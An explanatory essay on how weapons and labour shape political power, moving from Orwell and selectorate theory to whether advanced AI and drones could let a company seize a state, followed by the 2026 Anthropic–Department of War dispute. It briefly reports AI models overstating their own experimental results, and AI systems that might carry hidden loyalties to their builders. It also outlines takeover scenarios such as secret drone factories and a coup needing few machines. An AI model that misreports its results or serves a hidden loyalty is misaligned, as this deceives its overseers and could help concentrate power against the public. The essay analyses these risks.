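Mass military service is connected with the right to vote, but only loosely. Several countries extended the vote during or just after the First World War, including Britain, where many soldiers had been unable to vote. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without such a war, and the Soviet Union had more than 11 million people in uniform in 1945 while Stalin ruled as a dictator. A government that needs everyone to fight has a reason to treat its soldiers alike, but it can do so without holding free elections.

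The end of the mass army is another test of the theory. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and most of Europe followed over the next four decades, yet no Western democracy took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. Rights may last longer than the conditions that produced them. Economic policy fits the theory somewhat better. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that mass mobilisation created pressure to tax the rich heavily, and the top American income tax rate fell from 94% in 1944 to 37% in 2018. Many other things changed in those years, so the end of the draft can explain at most part of the fall.

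### Cheap rifles and insurgents

Orwell named the Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians (Ethiopians), Moroccans and Tibetans as peoples who had been able to fight for independence because rifles were easy to get. Their record was mixed. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but it also had an emperor, artillery and perhaps 100,000 men. The Boers lost to Britain in 1902, and France and Spain crushed the rebels in Morocco's Rif region in 1926.

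Insurgents did much better in the nuclear age, although Orwell had expected their position to become more hopeless. France left Algeria in 1962, two years after its first nuclear test. American troops left Vietnam in 1973, and Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. United Nations membership rose from 51 countries in 1945 to 144 in 1975, mostly because colonies became independent. Many of them gained independence without a war, because the colonial powers no longer had the money or the will to hold them.

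The AK-47, a cheap and sturdy Soviet assault rifle, made guerrilla war affordable, but rifles were rarely enough to win. China and the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with heavy weapons, and the North Vietnamese army used tanks to take Saigon in 1975. Victory usually didn't bring democracy either. Algeria and Vietnam both became one-party states. Cheap weapons helped these movements drive out foreigners, and the armed organisations that had fought the wars then ruled the population.

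### What Orwell got right and wrong

Orwell was largely right about relations between states. The bomb remained so hard to make that only nine countries have it today. The United States and the Soviet Union led rival blocs for more than 40 years, never used nuclear weapons on each other, and fought what came to be called the Cold War. He was less accurate about smaller countries, which multiplied and often defied the nuclear powers. The poor record of nuclear threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study also suggests that it is hard to use the bomb to coerce even a country that has no nuclear weapons.

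Orwell was mostly wrong about politics inside the nuclear states. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel have all kept competitive elections since they acquired the bomb. China and North Korea were dictatorships before they built theirs. South Africa's white minority government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and later gave up power after a 1994 election open to all adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that Orwell, like everyone else in 1945, did not foresee the collapse of a super-state. In 1989, before the Soviet Union broke up, crowds helped bring down communist governments across Eastern Europe even though Moscow had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

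A handful of democracies is a small sample, and the bomb did change some of them. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that in older kinds of war, a leader had to persuade a legislature to approve the war and millions of people to fight it, and either could refuse. An American president can order a nuclear attack without asking either. Scarry is right that this removed an important check on war. But the power to destroy a foreign country does not let a president cancel an election or jail a judge, because those acts would need the help of many other people.

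### Rulers who need help

Several writers have focused on a ruler's helpers instead of on weapons. The French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie, writing around 1550, asked why whole nations obey one man who has no power except what they give him. He attributed this partly to habit and partly to self-interest. Five or six people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, they have 600 dependants of their own, and those 600 have 6,000 more. He thought a people could free itself without fighting by refusing to serve.

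In a 1741 essay, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed because there are so many of them. Rulers therefore have only opinion to support them, meaning people's beliefs about who has a right to rule and whether obedience is in their interest. Hume applied this even to tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

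Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a method of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp reasoned that a government's money, skills and power to punish all come from people who could withhold them, and listed 198 ways to do so, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate inefficiency. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They reported that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The choice of method may not explain the whole difference, because people may turn to violence when their prospects are already poor. Chenoweth has found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded much less often since 2010.

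Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), concerns how many supporters a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. If a leader has a billion dollars to spend, each member of a winning coalition of 1,000 could receive a million dollars, but each member of a coalition of 500,000 would get only $2,000. With the larger coalition, the leader does better to spend the money on roads, schools and other things that benefit everyone.

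The size of the coalition also affects loyalty. Suppose the selectorate has a million members and a rival who takes over picks new supporters from it at random. A member of the 1,000-person coalition who helps the rival has a one in 1,000 chance of a place in the new one, and would be foolish to take the risk. In the 500,000-person coalition, the chance is one in two. Leaders with small coalitions are therefore more secure, because their supporters are rich and loyal.

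These theories help explain why the bomb left domestic politics largely intact. It let a government threaten enormous destruction with few people, but it replaced hardly anyone the government relied on at home. In 1955, the United States still had about 2.9 million people on active military duty. It also needed police, judges, clerks, teachers and taxpayers. Income and payroll taxes now provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue. In selectorate terms, American presidents needed as large a winning coalition after 1945 as before.

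### How few helpers are enough

Rulers have, however, often held down a hostile population with a small, well-paid force. In early 2011 more than 100,000 people protested in Bahrain, a Gulf monarchy with fewer than 600,000 citizens. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims. The ruling family is Sunni and had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. In March Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 soldiers and police, Bahrain's forces cleared the streets, and the monarchy survived.

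Oil income makes it easier for a government to pay such forces. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from oil or similar sources. Its government needs little from most citizens, so it can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families while ignoring many other people.

The objection is strong against La Boétie and Sharp, who hoped that the whole people would refuse to obey, but weaker against Hume, because Bahrain's rulers still needed obedient guards. Guards sometimes refuse. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, survived 13 years of revolt and civil war with help from Russia and Iran, but in late 2024 his badly paid army largely stopped fighting, and rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks. A ruler may need only 1% of the population to cooperate, but those people must be able to trust each other and expect the regime to last. The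 same coordination problem decides whether coups succeed.

### If machines replace the helpers

In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, the economist Noah Smith (2014) argued that automation, in the form of armed drones, could remove the need for even these guards. His version for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, described the past few centuries as the age of the gun. A farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman who had spent a lifetime learning to fight, so military success came to depend on motivating large numbers of people. Smith acknowledged that this "people power" had often served tyranny, but he wrote that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to stay in power, and that their regimes eventually softened.

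Smith expected autonomous drones to become cheaper than infantry at any scale. The owners of a robot army could then ignore public opinion, because robots would have no opinions. If robots also did most of the work, the rich would not need other people's labour or fear their anger, and could refuse to pay taxes to support them. He compared such a country to an oil state in which repression keeps getting cheaper.

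Smith returned to the subject in Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025). By then drones were causing most daily casualties in Ukraine, but people still piloted them, and skilled pilots were scarce. He expected AI to remove that limit soon. He also noted that earlier military technologies had spread long before they had their largest effects, because societies first had to reorganise to use them.

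Orwell's rule and Andreski's reasoning also lead to different predictions about drones. Small drones are cheap, so by Orwell's rule they should help the weak, and both rebels and governments have used them. Autonomous drones need almost no operators, so by Andreski's reasoning they should help a small elite. Much may depend on who controls production. Smith thinks China may be the only country to have mastered every part of drone production, and a government that controlled the factories could have millions of drones while rebels had hundreds.

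Smith's robot lords seize their advantage knowingly, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that populations could also lose power without anyone planning it. States have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments would replace these people with AI one function at a time, to compete with other states and to make administration cheaper and more reliable. Once companies' AI systems produced most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as in a rentier state.

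Kulveit and his co-authors identify two ways human security forces restrain a government. If it treats them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but officials who relied on AI to draft and interpret the law would understand and control less of what the state did. Redistributing the income from AI would keep people fed but also make them dependent on the state.

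Norway suggests that this outcome may not be inevitable. It became rich from oil after 1970 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong parties, courts and a capable civil service. Institutions can therefore survive when a government needs its people's money less. But Norway still relied on Norwegians to staff its army, police and ministries, and any of them could have refused an illegal order. No country has tested whether elections and courts can restrain a government that uses machines for all those jobs.

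Partial automation might have a different effect from complete automation. If a ruler still needed 500 technicians to keep the machines running, each technician would have more power to disrupt the state than an ordinary soldier has now. The ruler could also watch and bribe them much more easily than an army of 500,000.

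## What advanced AI would change for a private group seeking power

A private group that wanted to rule a modern state would need soldiers to fight for it and officials to carry out its orders. Nuclear weapons could not replace these people, but advanced AI might. In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and labourers. As of late 2026, no system is known to do all of this.

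### The argument

Even dictators need other people, and Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could replace those people. They estimate that by 2030 a large company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers around the clock, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that an executive who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people planning a seizure of power. Robots would do the physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced.

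Obedient machines would also remove much of the guesswork that decides coups, because a plotter whose forces were all machines would not have to persuade any officers to join.

Although an AI company can automate its own workforce, only a government can automate an army, and the government would normally control that army. Davidson and his co-authors warn that AI systems could have hidden loyalties to the people who built them, which might give a company control of a state's automated forces. Davidson also thinks that carefully designed military AI could be harder to recruit for a coup than human soldiers.

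A government with equally good AI could defend itself against a group that had replaced people with AI, so the Forethought paper also argues that a few people might have the strongest systems to themselves. According to the paper, fewer companies will probably stay at the frontier as costs rise, and it cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by early 2027. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. Inside a company, executives could limit dangerous capabilities to a few trusted people and exempt themselves from the limits. Once AI could do the research, most human researchers would no longer need access.

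The last premise is that progress could happen faster than outsiders learn about it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, research should speed up sharply, perhaps fitting a century of progress into a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Manhattan Project would have gone from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima in about three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, while legislatures, courts and police still worked at their usual pace.

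A company could overthrow a government by surprise only if all three premises held. If it still needed people, they could refuse to cooperate. If rivals had comparable AI, they could help the government, and if progress were slow, someone would have time to notice.

### Building an army in secret or in the open

On 80,000 Hours, Davidson described two forms of self-built hard power. In the secret form, AI begins to improve itself, and a company's systems quickly become so good at military technology that they surprise the rest of the world. The company starts making industrial robots, and a few of its factories also make small military drones. No people work in those factories, so no worker can report the drones. The company then uses them against the government.

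In the slower form, the company operates openly at first. It uses AI to improve materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, and most people welcome the economic growth. Eventually it controls so much industry that it could switch to making weapons within a few months, and Davidson thinks the threat to do so might be enough to seize power. The company might be a military contractor, which would give it a legitimate reason to own factories that can make weapons. It might also control firms that look independent but cannot compete without its AI. In an illustrative story from Forethought, the government tries to break up such a company as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the company's robots to build a drone army.

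An AI company of this kind would not depend on the government the way DuPont did at Hanford, because it could sell to the whole economy and pay for its own factories. Drones also need no material as hard to produce as uranium-235, so the main obstacle to a private nuclear programme has no close equivalent for drones.

A secret force could strike before anyone had prepared, but it would be small, and the people who run power stations, ministries and banks could still stop work. A company with robots throughout the economy could survive a general strike, but it would take years to grow that large, and everyone could watch it happen. The interviewer suggested that a president might protect such a company in return for help in staying in power, and Davidson agreed. The company would then be carrying out the takeover with part of the state, rather than as a purely private group.

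### Whether 10,000 drones could be enough

When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked for the smallest set of robots that could carry out a coup, Davidson said "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". He gave no calculation, but reasoned that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, which usually have several hundred soldiers each. Such a force seizes symbolic places, arrests the country's leaders and discourages other units from intervening, so it doesn't have to defeat the whole army. Davidson also assumed that the AI might be good enough at politics to build alliances and make the group look stronger than it was.

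Drones would be more useful than a nuclear bomb to a private group trying to seize a state. The group could threaten particular people without destroying the city, and could use some drones while keeping others as a threat. Davidson said that human soldiers are often unwilling to fire on protesters, but machines that follow any instruction would fire.

The comparison with battalions is weaker than it looks, because those battalions belonged to the army they were trying to win over. Their leaders had the rank and connections that Singh considers important, and officers elsewhere could imagine serving under them. A company that attacked the capital with drones would start with no rank. Most officers would probably expect their colleagues to fight back, and would fight back themselves. If the company had already won over some generals, a small force might be enough, but this would be largely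 a military coup.

The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how many drones a group might lose. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. A surprise attack on a city at peace would meet far less resistance at first, and drones that steer themselves are harder to jam. But the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, nearly all of them outside Washington, and state governors have their own National Guard troops, so the group would have to intimidate most of these forces without its drones ever encountering them.

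The guess also leaves out how the group would govern afterwards. Ten thousand small drones might be enough to remove a government, but they cannot guard prisoners for months, pay salaries or run a ministry. Davidson expects robots to replace workers who refuse to cooperate, though that would take millions of robots and the industry to maintain them.

### How much human work AI has replaced

AI has replaced human work fastest in the companies that build it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The horizon was about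 an hour in March 2025, and the paper found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year and reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in 22 months.

A 50% success rate on each task is too low for a secret plan. If a plan needed ten tasks in a row at that rate and nobody corrected the mistakes, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). The tasks measured also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

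The companies' own records show a similar gap between test results and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. Work that looked finished often contained errors that took people a long time to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's figures that the gap between real work and test-based forecasts is growing. This gap is a reason to distrust simple extrapolations, but OpenAI's estimated completion rate on these tasks still doubled in seven months.

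The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the reviewers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute most of the speed-up to AI, which was mainly helping human researchers rather than working alone. They saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but were not confident they had understood every possible one.

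Google DeepMind reported more modest figures in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building new AI was a major factor in recent gains.

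Inventing new methods is still difficult for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

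METR had earlier set six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, to which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) estimates that human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. The two best AI models gained about 1% and 1.5% in runs that could cost up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 of work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

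Robots have much further to go than software. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept for a narrow job in an orderly place. A factory that nobody enters would also need machines that can repair other machines and handle unexpected problems. Since 2001, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have built other robots unattended for weeks at a time, but people still supply and maintain its factories.

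By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work of programmers and research assistants, but people still directed the research. AI had replaced almost none of the soldiers, officials and technicians whose refusal could stop a takeover.

### Rivals with comparable AI

If several groups have equally good AI, none of them can easily use it to overpower the rest. The historical cases support this objection, since the Maxim guns that beat the Ndebele failed against well-armed Boers.

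Public evidence suggests that leads in AI are short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A government could run such a model on its own computers without an AI company's permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and each has a strong interest in stopping the others from taking over the country.

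These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether the companies could release them safely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) attributes the speed-up at Anthropic to unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The real gap between the leading companies and everyone else is therefore larger than three months, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

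Safety concerns can lead to exclusive access. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. One company thus decided who could use a dangerous capability and who could prepare for it. But this was far from one executive having sole use of the model, because many defenders had access to it, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

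Davidson has two replies to the objection about rivals. First, a company that waits six to twelve months to release its models could have a very large lead if progress became much faster. Second, people with access to good AI might not use it. Politicians might ignore an AI system's warning about a hypothetical threat, while the people planning a takeover followed AI advice every day. He agrees, though, that two independently developed superhuman systems would be a real protection, because investigators could use one to check the other.

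### Staff and outside observers

A company planning a takeover would have to hide the plan from thousands of employees, any of whom could go to the police or a newspaper. The Axios story is evidence that some might, since it describes what employees at two companies believed about secret models.

Davidson replies that conspirators usually begin with small steps they can justify, such as withholding a report or starting an undisclosed lobbying project, and go further as they come to trust each other. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers fitted cars with software that reduced pollution only during official tests. Many employees must have known, but they had not reported it when researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Employees would be more likely to object to overthrowing a government, which is a far more serious crime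 than cheating on a pollution test. But many might not know the purpose of their work, as most workers on the Manhattan Project did not.

Outsiders have a harder task with AI than with cars, because companies run their most advanced systems internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could gain great power this way without anyone noticing. They examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union and found that most could plausibly cover AI used only inside a company, but they saw little sign of anyone governing such use in practice.

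Outside scrutiny has improved since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review of Anthropic that autumn went further, but for the public version the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that outsiders struggle to get a good sense of the pace of development.

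Such reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, when Anthropic had newer models. All these reviews also depended on the companies' consent, which a company with something to hide would not give. Its refusal might look suspicious if its competitors had agreed, but suspicion does not always lead to quick action, as the slow police response to Aum Shinrikyo showed.

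### Factories, chips and electricity

An army of robots has to be manufactured, however capable the software. Engineers must build factories, install machinery, test prototypes and correct faults, and materials and machines limit how fast some of these steps can go. People nearby can also see the lorries, construction sites and new power lines.

The Forethought paper responds that AI could do years of design work in months and that automated factories would need no human workers. The more troubling possibility is that people would see the factories and not recognise their purpose. A plant that makes delivery robots or camera drones looks innocent, and Davidson expects disagreement about how easily a company could convert it to military production. In contrast, a uranium enrichment plant or plutonium reactor has few other uses at the scale needed for weapons.

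An AI company also depends on other companies' products. Davidson points out that only one company, TSMC, can make the most advanced computer chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Drones need motors, batteries and cameras. A private company would have to build a whole supply chain itself or buy such parts, which leaves records and gives suppliers some influence.

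These dependencies affect a company's growth more than its existing strength. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the company could keep using its existing chips for years. Electricity is different because a data centre needs it constantly, so a utility could disable one by cutting the supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a big power station produces. Some companies have installed gas turbines on site, but those need fuel, which usually comes through someone else's pipeline.

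### How slowly technology spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. In their view, adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a company could not count on AI for the political skill that Davidson assumes in his guess about drones.

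*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies a broader group of experts who expect AI to replace many workers without giving anyone an overwhelming military advantage. Their view fits most of military history, since rivals usually had time to copy new weapons.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the open, industrial form of self-built hard power, in which a company has to transform much of the economy. It is a weaker objection to the secret form, because a company can adopt its own inventions without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption by the armed forces could even make a surprise attack easier. If they took ten years to adopt AI weapons and a company took one, the gap between them would widen. Davidson notes that the military might move slowly because it feared coups.

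### If AI research is automated

Several of these objections would weaken if AI could do all the work of AI research. Anthropic's productivity figures help show why automating the last part of that work matters so much. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The polls may exaggerate, but both figures could be right.

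If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. If k is 12, AI has to help with about 55% of the work to double the project's pace. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the project's speed-up to ten times. Only complete automation removes that limit, and experiments would still take computing time.

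Such a speed-up would weaken the objection about rivals most. Suppose one company is three months ahead when it automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast. Over the next three months it makes 30 months of progress at the old pace while its rival makes three, so its lead grows from three months of progress to 30. If the rival then automates its own research and moves equally fast, the lead stays at 30 months. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive, at least in software.

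Employees would also be less of a safeguard, because a company with automated research would need few human researchers who might notice what it was doing. People in its data centres, finance department and suppliers would still see part of it. Outside reviewers would have less time, because if research moved ten times faster, a 16-week delay like METR's could cover more than three years of progress at the old pace.

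Physical production would remain the hardest part to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Better software cannot make concrete set ten times as fast or build a power line. But it might help a company use existing factories better or design weapons that need fewer factories. A group building its own hard power in secret would rely on such shortcuts, and nobody has shown how many there are.

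Forecasters disagree about how soon full automation could come. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts it less than a year away. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The poor results in Epoch AI's test and Naam's comparison with real work point to a later date, but models are improving so quickly that results a few months old may already be outdated.

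Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen. He told 80,000 Hours that power is still widely distributed, and that the people who share it can foresee the danger and have good reason to prevent it. But he is not confident that the chance of a tiny group taking over the United States, by any route, is below 1%.

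## Whether governments would leave such a technology in private hands

Davidson's scenarios assume that an AI company keeps control of its systems until they are powerful enough to threaten the state. A government might step in before then. The American government never had to take the atomic bomb from a company, because the Army paid for the plants and Congress banned private nuclear weapons in 1946, before any company had tried to build one. By contrast, private investors paid for most of frontier AI, and the government became a customer. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its technology in two ways, and the dispute went to court.

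### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was too unreliable for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could find out about people.

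These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude, and once the department had a copy of the model, the company could not alter it or shut it down. Elon Musk had more direct power over Ukraine's forces in 2022, because his company ran the satellites they depended on. Anthropic's main leverage was its ability to withhold its next model.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using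 Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The lost contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, while the department's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Hegseth's order to contractors was more dangerous, because Anthropic relied on chips and computing power from companies that also worked for the military.

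### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two lawsuits. On 27 August Lin ruled in its favour on the first designation. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She read the law as covering only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and found that it did not allow Hegseth to make contractors cut all ties with a company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

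On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law behind the designation requires a reasonable judgement that a product is risky, but not bad intent. A model that would not work during a military operation could get people killed whatever its maker intended. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malice.

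The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some questions at one agency. Lin had found what was apparently the same episode minor, because the agency was a public health body using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability, in theory, to supply updates. That worry applies to every company that trains AI for an army, and it is close to Davidson's fear of hidden loyalties. But by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, rather than build its own models.

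Lin's ruling permanently blocked one designation, but the other is still in force, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

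Neither side had won outright by December. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael saying the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in its operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

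### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith described the dispute as a "fundamental and inevitable" conflict between the corporation and the nation-state, which he said must have a monopoly on the use of force. He quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that Amodei, unlike the president, is not elected. Thompson imagined a private company that developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, and wrote that the government would have every reason to destroy the company. He accepted that current AI was obviously not that powerful. Smith also quoted Alex Karp, who runs Palantir and is one of its large shareholders. Karp, whose company sells AI software to the military, warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military,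 the country would nationalise its technology.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, agreed that a private company probably shouldn't set policy for the armed forces. But he thought the government should simply have cancelled the contract, and that it had attacked the principle of private property by threatening to ruin a company that refused its terms. Ball and Thompson could both be right, because Ball's argument is about the government's methods in 2026 and Thompson's is about what any government would do if AI became as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

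Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, went further and argued in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that a technology so dangerous should be publicly owned. He noted that Amodei himself had compared the most powerful future systems to weapons-grade nuclear material. He suggested that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admitted the idea sounded outlandish. The company's November valuation was many times the EU's annual budget of about €190 billion, and an American president can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds.

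The opposing view is that AI is a general-purpose civilian technology, more like electricity than plutonium. Almost all of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers other than the department, who use the same kind of model to write software or answer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, also warn that restricting it to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has argued that these companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. In late 2024 he said Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had done with parts of nuclear physics.

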